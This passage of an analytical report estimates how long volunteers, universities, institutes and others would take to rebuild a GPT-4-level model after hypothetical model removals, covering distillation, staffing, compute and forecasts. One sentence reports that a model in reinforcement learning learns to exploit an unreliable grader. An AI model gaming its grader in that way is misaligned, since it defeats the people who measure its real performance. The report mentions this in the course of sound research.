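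Paino was talking about people with OpenAI's resources. His five to ten people would start with working code, prepared data, settings that suit large models, and colleagues who run the cluster. Much of this is the training pipeline that an outside group would lack. He supported his answer with the example of GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability whose training shared much with the work on GPT-4.5, according to Fedotkin (2025) in *OpenAI engineers*. The remark was also a quick answer in conversation, and OpenAI has not tested it publicly. GPT-4.5 was difficult even for OpenAI. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the recording, mentions extensive planning and unexpected problems as the systems grew.

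| Project | People | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25 | core team |
| OPT-175B | 11 | core team |
| Olmo 3 | 67 | all authors, 30 of them core contributors |
| Apertus | 90 | core team, leads and other contributors |
| Trinity Large | 66 | everyone credited at the three companies |
| Mirendil-Base | 1 | the researcher in charge |
| GPT-4 again, at OpenAI | 5 to 10 | Paino's guess |

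Much of the variation in headcount comes from who is counted. Arcee's report names 23 individual authors, 16 from Arcee and 7 from Prime Intellect. Adding Arcee's 13 additional contributors and 30 people at DatologyAI brings the total to 66. The DatologyAI group shows how much of the labour goes into preparing text rather than the training run. The credits don't record hours, and some of these people may have helped for only a week.

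A reasonable guess is that a non-corporate group would need five to ten experienced engineers for the training run and another ten to twenty people for data, testing and post-training. A group that copies a published recipe and uses an existing dataset could manage with fewer. A volunteer group would need more people, because most volunteers can give only a few hours a week.

Salaries are now a larger share of the cost than they were in the GPT-3 era, when an average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on staff. Twenty people at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, nearly three times the $1.4 million for a final training run of 1e24 FLOP. If agents can do most of the hands-on work, they would reduce one of the largest costs of a rebuild. A project would still need the few people who can tell a promising result from a misleading one, and non-profits already struggle to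 keep them.

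## What the removal would take away besides the weights

Most of the cheap projects of 2025 and 2026 had help from models that somebody else had trained. Other models wrote many of the worked solutions behind Olmo 3 and trillions of tokens of text for Trinity, and coding agents wrote nearly all of Mirendil's software. If the removal also deleted the models that helped, a rebuild would cost more than the recent projects suggest.

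| What a rebuilder would still have | One-lab removal | Closed-lab removal | Full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to learn from | all except GPT-4 | downloadable ones, such as GLM-5.2 | only models weaker than GPT-4 |
| Coding agents | all | those that run on downloadable models | hardly any |
| Model-written text in public datasets | yes | yes | yes, unless somebody deletes it too |
| Published methods and code | yes | yes | yes |
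| People who have trained large models | yes | yes | yes |

### How one model learns from another

Distillation used to have a narrower meaning than it has now, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In the original method, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and training pushes the student towards the same probabilities by minimising

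loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for that token)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, with a probability of 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. After "the capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney, so the student also learns which wrong answer is nearly right.

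This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The more common method today is to have the teacher write text and train the student to predict it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that this method also works when outsiders can't see inside the teacher. Such text can be used at several stages of training, and a full removal would affect some stages much more than others.

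The removal would affect pretraining least. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of web pages and model-written text. When a third of the text was web pages rewritten by a model, training on large amounts of text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than with unfiltered web pages. A group that starts from a well-filtered collection would probably gain less. Rewritten pages alone brought no speed-up, and textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch did worse alone than web pages. The rewriting model was only Mistral 7B, which is far weaker than GPT-4, and larger models did not write better training text. A full removal would leave models like Mistral 7B in place.

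A group could go back to paying people to write examples of how to follow instructions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If 50,000 answers took half an hour each at $40 an hour, they would cost $1 million. Volunteers could also do this work without owning any chips.

Long written-out reasoning is harder to buy from people, but a model can learn it by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the DeepSeek-V3 base model without example solutions. R1-Zero scored 88.8 on MMLU and 75.8 on GPQA, but it did badly on open-ended requests and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek needed example answers and more training to turn the method into a usable product.

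Models also filter web pages and grade answers. The filtered collections are already public, and a program can check answers in maths and coding. Weaker models or people would have to grade everything else. DeepSeek also had difficulty grading tasks such as writing, and it limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred steps because a model in training learns to exploit an unreliable grader.

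### How much distillation saves

In April 2026 Epoch AI analysed how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up with them. These companies could invent better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or learn from the leaders' models. Epoch doubts that the first two help them much more than they help the leaders, who have more chips for experiments and can copy too. That objection matters less for a rebuild, because GPT-4's level stays fixed while other groups catch up.

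Epoch's best-documented case of learning from a stronger model is the distillation of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used R1 to write 800,000 examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on that text. (Epoch's notes incorrectly describe this as matching R1's probabilities.) The table also includes R1-Zero and a Qwen model that had only reinforcement learning. AIME 2024 is a difficult maths competition. The MATH scores, except GPT-4's, are for a sample of 500 problems.

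| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Zero, no example solutions | 37 billion | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
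| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | unknown | not reported | 42.5 | about 36 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model is clearly better than the one that learned by trial and error alone, but the advantage varies a lot between developers. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares averages over several tests and finds a lead of 13 points for distillation in DeepSeek's experiment but less than 2 points in a similar one by the French company Mistral. The model that learned by trial and error alone still scores far above GPT-4 on MATH and GPQA. A group that lost its source of example reasoning would end up with a weaker model, but it would probably still at least match GPT-4 on these tests, provided its base model was as good as Alibaba's.

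Distillation takes very little compute for anyone who has a teacher model. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes 7.7e20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the working figure of 1e24 FLOP for reaching GPT-4's level.

The total saving from distillation is harder to estimate. In Epoch's comparison, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less than those with the same MATH scores. This large difference suggests that the distilled models had learned to do well on particular kinds of problem. OpenAI's "mini" models give a broader comparison. They plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons.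 But the small models are worse at recalling facts. Epoch guesses, weakly by its own account, that the saving for a model with broad abilities is several-fold but less than tenfold.

A non-corporate project has measured a similar saving on small models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) presents three models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters that learned from an existing 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. They needed 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion and cost 2 to 10 times less to train than comparable small models from other developers. These figures leave out the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, which cost more than eight times as much as training the three small models together.

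A group that had lost every teacher would have to train one before it could use distillation. In experiments with teachers and students of up to 12.6 billion parameters, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025, *Distillation Scaling Laws*) found that distillation saved compute if a teacher already existed or would teach several students. If a teacher had to be trained for only one student, it was better to train the student directly. So the first group to rebuild after a full removal should expect no saving from distillation, but later groups could distill from its model if it published the weights.

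Some commentators think distillation is overrated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from strong models is an excellent start for learning to reason, but argues that Chinese companies would not slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing it would cause a "temporary setback" and hurt independent laboratories most, because the big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Universities and non-profits are in the same position as the independent laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but if the accusation is true, the three companies evidently considered the data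 very valuable.

### What the saving is worth in each removal

Removing one lab would preserve the whole saving from distillation, and removing the closed labs would preserve nearly all of it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert suggests that open-weight models may even be easier to distill from than private ones, since developers can modify and experiment with them.

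The working figure of 1e24 FLOP assumes no stronger teacher, so training could take less compute in these two removals. If a teacher cut compute by a factor of three to five, training would take between 2e23 and 3.3e23 FLOP. A full removal would allow no such reduction. Several of the models that make 1e24 look plausible, including Olmo 3 and Trinity, had teachers, so the upper half of the range of 3e23 to 3e24 is more likely than the lower half.

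However, a full removal as defined here would leave behind much of the text that the deleted models wrote. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek added no synthetic text when it pretrained DeepSeek-V3, but some of the web pages it used contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Ai2 has published the training text for Olmo 3, including the parts that other models wrote. A rebuilder could download that text and train a new model on the deleted models' output.

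Anyone who wanted to rule this out could easily delete the public example sets, but would also have to remove model-written pages from the web collections, and nobody can reliably tell which pages those are. The simplest approach would be to use only copies of the web from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A group limited to those copies would be in roughly the position OpenAI was in when it made GPT-4, though with better chips and several more years of published methods. It also could not train on any of the code and research put online since then.

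### Losing the coding agents

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much longer a training project would take without coding agents. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that AI's help with leading companies' own research was perhaps "noticeable but not game-changing". Mirendil's unverified account suggests a much larger effect.

After a closed-lab removal, groups could still run agents on models such as GLM-5.2. After a full removal, they would have models that can complete a line of code or write a short function, but probably none that could find a fault in a training run without supervision.

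A rough estimate of the loss is

extra work = coding work with agents × (speed-up from agents − 1)

Suppose 20 people need six months, or 120 person-months, to prepare and carry out a rebuild with agents. If a third of that time goes into writing and debugging software, the coding work is 40 person-months.

| Speed-up from agents | Extra person-months | Delay for the team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 8 | less than two weeks |
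| 2 times | 40 | two months |
| 5 times | 160 | eight months |

Eight months looks too long for an experienced team. An 11-person team at Meta finished OPT-175B in 78 days without such agents, and far more training code is public now, some of it written by agents. A delay of one to three months seems reasonable for a full-time team. About seven extra engineers could make up a two-month delay, if the group could find them. A part-time group would lose more time. Cottier estimates that lacking GPT-3's code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as Meta, and at that ratio volunteers would lose four months to a year. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, mainly because nobody knows how much the agents speed up the work.

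### Unpublished methods and skilled people

Outsiders don't have the companies' private methods, so deleting the files that describe them would affect outsiders only if they could otherwise have obtained those methods, for example by hiring someone who knew them. Such hiring would still be possible, because people would remember the methods after the files were gone.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tries to measure how much private methods are worth. The economists behind it collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and related their training compute to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their equation is

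log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures how much better one company does than the rest. A developer effect of d is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d ÷ 0.79). Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes it about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek's 0.28 makes it 2.3 times as efficient, a difference that is statistically indistinguishable from no advantage.

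Part of this advantage comes from distillation, because the study counts teacher models as part of the secret sauce. Microsoft and Nvidia have the two largest developer effects. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on model-written textbooks, and Nvidia distilled its Minitron models from larger ones. A full removal would have taken away some of both companies' apparent skill.

The individual figures are also shaky. Nvidia seems to drop from near the top to last place when the comparison is limited to larger models from major developers. The compute figures for many private models are guesses by outsiders, and most of the 809 models are adapted versions of a much smaller number of base models. Efficiency also varies within companies, with a 41-fold gap between models near the top of the range and those near the bottom.

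Compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models of each period, so secret methods can't have been decisive for them. Secret methods matter more at lower levels of performance, and GPT-4's level is now well below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach one low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, with shared and private improvements contributing about equally. Outsiders would get only the shared improvements, a reduction of about sevenfold.

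Published methods are not always complete either. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online discussion, one participant recalls that getting Google's Gemma to run properly took a decent amount of work, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty version of the code. The same person guesses that working out an unknown design from its weights could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished inventions it contained. That range is too wide for planning, but it shows why the skill of people who have done the work before is so valuable.

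### AlphaFold 2 and knowing that it can be done

A rebuilder would also know that a model like GPT-4 is possible, which OpenAI could not know in advance. The best test of how much this helps comes from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, which won a scientific competition by a wide margin in late 2020. DeepMind described the main ideas at the competition's conference but published neither the code nor the details.

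Baek, DiMaio and colleagues started from that outline in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021). They learned from it, for example, that AlphaFold 2 worked directly on the coordinates of atoms and that DeepMind had trained all the parts of the system together. They tried many ways of combining these ideas and arrived at their own design, RoseTTAFold. Their paper appeared in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's and about seven months after the competition.

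RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but didn't match it, averaging 80.3% against 90.2% by Epoch AI's reading of a chart in the paper. Baek and colleagues think limited chip memory may have held them back, since it restricted the size of the models they could try and forced them to train on pieces of large proteins. They were an unusually strong team, whose laboratory had come second to DeepMind in the competition. Epoch estimates that the training run used 1.4e21 FLOP, about one seven-hundredth of what a GPT-4-level model now seems to need.

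Another academic project, OpenFold, later matched AlphaFold 2 almost exactly. *OpenProteinSet* reports that this open copy averaged 73.8 on 90 test structures, against 74.6 for the original. But because doing everything from scratch would have cost too much, the team generated part of the training data with AlphaFold 2's own weights, which would be gone after a full removal.

Once somebody shows that something is possible, others often repeat it soon afterward. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with much less compute, and Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. Knowing that a method works helps a group decide where to look and makes it easier to raise money, but it doesn't shorten the training run or supply any chips. EleutherAI knew that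 GPT-3 was possible and still couldn't get enough compute. The effect also doesn't justify a shorter estimate for rebuilding GPT-4 now, because the teams behind Olmo, Apertus and Trinity already knew that such models were possible, so their timelines include the benefit.

### Would anyone rebuild?

All these estimates assume that somebody would try. Around the end of 2023, people debated online what would happen if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic closed.

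One side thought replacements would be slow to appear. The founders of these companies had pursued general AI when few investors took it seriously. On this view, success requires a single organisation to have talent, billions of dollars and leaders with a definite goal. If the three companies closed, their staff would scatter into small firms competing for the same money, and each would move more slowly. Even Meta, with all its resources, had failed to match GPT-4.

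The other side replied that new teams would form as long as chips were on sale. Many people could now see how much money was at stake, and the investors would still have their money. Inventions seldom depend on one inventor, and EleutherAI had shown that outsiders would copy a model out of conviction.

The two sides disagreed less about GPT-4 than about AI in general. The sceptics accepted that plenty of companies would keep building and selling large language models, and doubted only that these companies would have the vision to reach human-level AI. Rebuilding GPT-4 doesn't require that vision, because the target already exists.

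The remark about Meta soon became outdated. In April 2024 the company released Llama 3 70B, whose score is within GPT-4's uncertainty interval. The prediction that scattered staff would form new teams has held up better. Mirendil's staff left leading laboratories and soon found investors, though the people and money went to another company rather than a non-profit.

The attempts to rebuild GPT-3 support the claim that concentration matters, since small company teams worked much faster than large groups of volunteers. But Ai2 and the Swiss universities have since organised large training runs without aiming to build human-level AI.

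The debate left out competition for resources, which could matter more to non-corporate groups than lost direction. After a full removal, companies would be rebuilding at the same time and bidding for the same engineers and chips. If rental prices doubled, a final run of 1e24 FLOP would cost $2.8 million instead of $1.4 million. An institute like Ai2 could still pay that, but it might wait months for 1,000 chips. If the companies had closed instead, their chips would be idle and their engineers would need jobs, which might be a public laboratory's best chance to rebuild the model.

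## How long each group would need: estimates and what drives them

A rebuild has four phases. The group finds people and chips, prepares its data and code while testing the recipe on small models, does the final pretraining run, and then post-trains and tests the model. Past projects give a fast and a slow example of each phase, although several of the fast examples come from companies.

| Phase | Fast case | Slow case |
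|---|---|---|
| People and chips | 10 days for Tsinghua's GLM-130B, once a company had offered chips | over 14 months for EleutherAI, which never found enough chips for GPT-3 |
| Data, code and small experiments | about 6 weeks at the company Meta (OPT-175B) | about 14 months for BigScience (BLOOM) |
| Final run | 33 days at the company Arcee (Trinity Large) | three to five months for the company-run network behind Covenant-72B |
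| Post-training | 9 days at Ai2 (Olmo 3) | 30 days at Ai2 (Olmo 3.1) |

The second row is each project's duration minus the computing time of its final run, so it includes some repairs and restarts.

A training phase can use little compute and still take a long time. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian company's model, puts the whole training pipeline at 250,000 chip-hours, or about €500,000. Post-training used only 4,000 of those hours but took about 10 of the 41 days. The chips spent much of that phase generating text, waiting for each other or running tests, and utilisation stayed well below 10%. Post-training is also hard to plan. Ettinger and colleagues say there is less theory to guide it, so a team has to run several experiments to find good settings for each new base model.

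Some of the work can overlap. A group can collect and filter text while it waits for chips, and people can write example answers during the final run. But the final run can't start before the group has settled on a recipe, and post-training can't finish without the finished base model. That gives

total time = finding people + preparation + final run + post-training

Preparation takes as long as the human work or the experiments, whichever is longer. If the group runs its experiments on the same chips as the final run, they take

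time for experiments = (experiment multiplier − 1) × time for the final run

where the experiment multiplier is the compute of the whole project divided by that of the final run.

### Estimates for each group

The estimates below are this reference's own calculations. They cover training a new model from random weights, not downloading one that survived the removal.

A group can't know in advance how much compute it will need, so it would sensibly plan for an amount that has already worked. If it can learn from other models, that amount is about 1e24 FLOP, roughly what Ai2 used for Olmo 3, with a low case of 3e23 and a high case of 3.3e24. After a full removal, the best guide is the 3.3e24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. The low case is then 1e24, and the high case is two runs of 3.3e24, because the Swiss universities' experience with Apertus suggests that a first large run can go wrong without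 anyone noticing in time.

The other inputs differ between groups. Each set of three numbers is a low, central and high value.

| Group | Computing speed | People and preparation (months) | Extra after a full removal (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer network | that of the Covenant-72B network | 3.5, 11, 14 | 4, 8, 12 |
| University group | 256 H100s | 1.5, 8.5, 14 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Non-profit institute | 1,000 H100s | 1.5, 5, 9.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
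| Public supercomputer | 4,000 H100s | 1.5, 8.5, 14 | 1, 2, 3 |

The 1.5-month figure is Meta's six weeks and assumes that a team already exists. The 14-month figure comes from BigScience. The lowest value for volunteers is the length of the whole Mirendil project, which one researcher at that company reports finishing with AI agents. Ai2 had at most six and a half months between two generations of Olmo to work on its recipe. The institute's central value is the midpoint between that interval and Meta's six weeks, plus a month for hiring. Its high value is Ai2's full interval plus three months. The value for university groups and supercomputer centres is Ai2's full interval plus two months. The 256 H100s are together about as fast as the 768 older chips that Tsinghua borrowed for GLM-130B.

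The last column gives the earlier rough estimate of how much time losing coding agents would add. Removing the closed labs adds a quarter of that time, since agents based on downloadable models would still be available. Post-training takes 10 days, one month or two months, depending on the case. Utilisation is 40%, or 30% in the high case, and the volunteers' high case uses the slower of the two speeds estimated for Covenant's network. The experiment multiplier is 3 for institutes and supercomputers. It is 1.5 for the other two groups, as it was for EleutherAI, because they would have little capacity for more experiments.

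An individual would mostly be waiting for prices to fall. A run of 1e24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million today, and a person who can pay that is much like a small institute, so the first row of the next table is for people with far smaller budgets. The low estimate is based on a budget of $10,000 and a price that falls 3.9-fold a year. The central estimate uses the same budget with a 2.5-fold annual fall, and the high estimate uses a budget of $1,000 with a 2.5-fold annual fall.

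| Group | One-lab removal | Closed-lab removal | Full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3, 5, 9 years | 3, 5, 9 years | 4, 7, 10 years |
| Volunteer network | 5, 17, 53 months | 6, 19, 53 months | 13, 38, 96 months |
| University group | 3, 13, 32 months | 3, 14, 33 months | 7, 24, 52 months |
| Non-profit institute | 2, 7, 18 months | 2, 7, 18 months | 4, 11, 23 months |
| Public supercomputer | 2, 10, 17 months | 2, 10, 18 months | 3, 12, 21 months |

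Each range runs from everything going well to everything going badly, so most real projects should fall well inside it. The central values could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they are in line with the little direct evidence there is. Ai2 took about nine months to get from one 32-billion-parameter generation to Olmo 3.1, compared with seven in the table, and *Report on Frontier Model Training* treats a year as a good upper bound for designing and training a frontier model.

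The supercomputer has four times the institute's chips but wouldn't finish sooner in the central case, because its operators would first have to assemble a team and learn to run such a long job. There are also few such supercomputers outside industry. In Epoch AI's data, industry's share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

The longest times for universities and volunteers are probably too pessimistic. They include final runs of well over a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If methods and chips improve quickly enough, a group that starts later can finish first. With steady improvement, the longest run worth starting at once is

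longest sensible run = 1 year ÷ ln(improvement per year)

If progress is 3.9-fold a year, the limit on the length of a training run is just under nine months. A university that keeps its old chips gains only from better methods, perhaps 3-fold a year, so its limit is about 11 months. In the discussion of *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a defender of the limit still expects a bound of roughly a year to hold while progress continues at its recent pace. The bound might not hold after a full removal, because the companies responsible for much of that progress would be rebuilding too.

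### One estimate step by step

The central estimate of 11 months for a non-profit institute after a full removal starts with the final run. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 4e17 operations per second, so

3.3e24 FLOP ÷ 4e17 FLOP per second = 8.25 million seconds, or about 95 days

That is 2.3 million chip-hours, or $4.6 million at $2 an hour. The assumed utilisation is realistic even for groups without DeepSeek's engineers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39 to 42% utilisation on up to 160 chips with standard open software, though for much smaller models, which are easier to train efficiently.

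Finding people takes one month. The human part of the preparation takes six months, including two to make up for the missing coding agents. With a multiplier of 3, the experiments need twice as much computing as the final run, so they take 191 days on the same chips. That is about a week longer than the human part, so the experiments determine how long the preparation takes. Post-training takes another month.

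| Phase | Months |
|---|---|
| Finding people | 1.0 |
| Preparation and experiments | 6.3 |
| Final run | 3.1 |
| Post-training and tests | 1.0 |
| Total | 11.4 |

The computing for the whole project would cost about $14 million, excluding salaries and any further computing for post-training. This assumes the institute controls all 1,000 chips from the second month. If it had to queue for them, the experiments and everything after them would be delayed.

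### What changes the answer most

The next table changes one input of this estimate at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Total time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 4,000 to 256 | 9 to 39 |
| Team skill: months for people and preparation | 2.5 to 17 | 7 to 21 |
| FLOP needed | 3e23 to 6.6e24 | 8 to 21 |
| Experiment multiplier | 1.5 to 5 | 11 to 18 |
| Utilisation | 50% to 30% | 11 to 15 |

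The number of chips matters most, because too few chips slow both the experiments and the final run. With 256 chips and a multiplier of 3, the experiments alone would take two years. The university group in the main table needs 24 months rather than 39 because it is limited to half a run's worth of experiments, which makes failure more likely.

Team skill and the FLOP requirement come next, with effects of similar size. A strong team saves time by preparing faster and needing fewer experiments. The best time of seven months assumes both Meta's speed and a multiplier of 1.5. An experienced team that ran the full set of experiments would still have to wait six months for its chips.

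The experiment multiplier makes no difference below about 3, because the human work takes that long anyway. How much a rebuilder has to spend on experiments is uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses figures that became available when the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Besides final training runs, the companies' compute goes to experiments at various scales, generating text with models, and training models they never release. Epoch AI says that both companies spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from what the leaders have already done. But they are trying to improve on existing models, while a rebuilder can stop at GPT-4's level and skip most ideas that might not work.

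Choosing the training text can take little computing time. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to find a good mix of texts, used about 34,000 chip-hours for the experiments it reports, or about 51,000 including preliminary work and failed jobs. A cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do all of this work in a little over two days. However, its models had at most 4 billion parameters, and Apertus ran into problems at 70 billion.

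If human preparation takes six months, the final run is the longest phase only for groups with fewer than about 520 H100s. If preparation takes four months and 1e24 FLOP are enough, the threshold is about 240. For any group with a multiplier above 2 that runs its experiments on the same chips as the final run, the experiments take longer than the final run, however many chips the group has.

The extreme case is Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta, which by Lee's figures can do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. The 3.3e24 FLOP of the worked example would take it about five hours, if a single run could use all its chips efficiently. The institute would still need eight months, because its people would work no faster. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, but using it would shorten this rebuild by only a few more hours.

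A group could train a GPT-4-class model on old chips if it had enough of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* estimates how large a training run could have been in 2012 on the GTX 580, the gaming card that researchers used that year for AlexNet, an image-recognition program. The simulator tries different ways of dividing the model and its training text among the cards, estimates how long they would spend exchanging data, and finds the largest run that keeps them reasonably busy for three months. That run is 1e26 FLOP, almost five times the estimate for GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million cards at about $300 each, or roughly $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for the chips that OpenAI used.

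Nobody has built anything like this, and the simulation relies on guesses about how fast the cards could exchange data. Scaling its result down to 1e24 FLOP suggests that training would take about 160,000 of the 2012 cards, which would have cost $48 million new. The published methods matter more to a rebuilder than a decade of better chips, because even with these cards, nobody in 2012 knew how to train a model like GPT-4, let alone with so little compute.

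### What published forecasts measure

Several people have published forecasts that sound like answers to the same question, but most of them are about price.

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, calculated that it would take about 12 years for the cost of training GPT-4 to fall to $1,000. They started from $100 million and halved the cost every nine months:

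100,000,000 × 0.5^(months ÷ 9) = 1,000

The solution is 150 months after GPT-4's release, in the second half of 2035. The halving time comes from research on image recognition and covers only the compute needed, so the calculation leaves out falling chip prices. The compute needed for language models may also be falling faster. For October 2026, the formula gives $3.7 million, compared with the estimate above of $1.4 million for 1e24 FLOP. If the price fell 3.9-fold a year from $1.4 million, it would reach $1,000 in early 2032. Chan and colleagues wanted to show that individuals would depend on downloadable models for a long time, and their figure is close to the one in the table's row for individuals. It has little bearing on institutes, which can already afford the run.

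An earlier forecast was much more optimistic. In June 2023, the investor David Friedberg said the cost of a GPT-4 equivalent would fall from $400 million to between $5 million and $10 million in 18 months, according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks predictions from a business podcast. DeepSeek-V3 appeared exactly 18 months later with a quoted price of $5.6 million. The forecast was impressive, but the $400 million was OpenAI's whole spending, while the $5.6 million covered only the rent for DeepSeek's final training run.

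Users of Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, have traded on several related questions. The prices here are from copies of the pages made in 2025 and may have changed since.

The least trustworthy price was on Manifold's *Will $10,000 worth of AI hardware be able to train a GPT-3*, which asks about training in under an hour by the end of 2027. It stood at 16% in September 2025, but the chance must be close to zero. The rules exclude better algorithms, so the hardware would have to do GPT-3's full 3.1e23 operations in 3,600 seconds. That would take 87,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak speed, and a single H100 costs more than $10,000.

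Manifold's question *Before 2028, will anyone train a GPT-4-level model in a minute?* stood at 14% in April 2025. It tests a prediction by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and training 1,440 such models in a day would also count. If Lee's projection for the Wisconsin site is right, that data centre could do about 155 runs of 1e24 FLOP a day by the end of 2027. It could do 1,440 a day if a GPT-4-level model then took 1.1e23 FLOP. However, the question covers only how fast a huge company's data centre could train the model once all the preparation is done.

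In July 2025, traders gave a 78% chance that someone would train a model of GPT-4's quality for under $10,000 by 2030, according to a list of related questions on Manifold's *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained*. The price would have to fall 4.6-fold a year from $1.4 million to reach $10,000 by the start of 2030, or 3.2-fold a year to reach it by the end. If it fell 3.9-fold a year, it would reach $10,000 around the middle of 2030, so 78% seems somewhat high.

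A claim to have rebuilt GPT-4 on a particular budget would probably lead to arguments about costs and benchmark scores, as happened with GPT-3. Manifold's *Will it cost less than 100k USD to train and run* asked whether a model within that budget would beat GPT-3 on every benchmark in OpenAI's paper by the end of 2024. In April 2025 the question was still unresolved, with the market at 85%. The best candidate was Meta's smallest Llama 2, which took 184,320 A100 GPU-hours to train. One participant valued these at $0.50 an hour, the cost to somebody who owns the chips for their whole lifespan, and got about $92,000. At $2 an hour, the total would be $369,000. Nobody in the discussion had found published scores for all the benchmarks.

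OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s in 14.8 days. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, the source of the 170-fold saving for GPT-3, suggests that the company could now train an equally good model on an equivalent cluster in under an hour. This estimate covers only the final run, at a company with private methods.

### Why open models being four months behind is not the answer

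According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. This lag mainly reflects how quickly some companies follow others, because nearly all the open-weight models near the top of Epoch's table come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It doesn't show that non-corporate groups could rebuild any model in four months.

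It also measures the time between two releases, and a follower may have started long before the leader's model came out. A group rebuilding after a removal would start only after the existing model was gone. Followers can also learn from the leaders' models, which a full removal would prevent.

The lag also depends on what people measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones, so a four-month lag would become nearly eight. It adds that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

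The wait was much longer for GPT-4 itself. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual programming tasks, and the first to do so was Meta's largest Llama 3. The first non-corporate model to match it, Olmo 3.1, took 33 months and needed long reasoning. Neither figure measures how long a determined group would need now, since the necessary compute has fallen so much, but the difference between them shows that the lag between companies can badly understate the lag for everyone else.

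The same table supports the view that reaching GPT-4's level no longer takes an unusual amount of compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took 4.2e24 to 5.8e24 FLOP to train, less than twice DeepSeek-V3's compute. All three score about 19 to 22 points above GPT-4.

### Deleting models or capping compute

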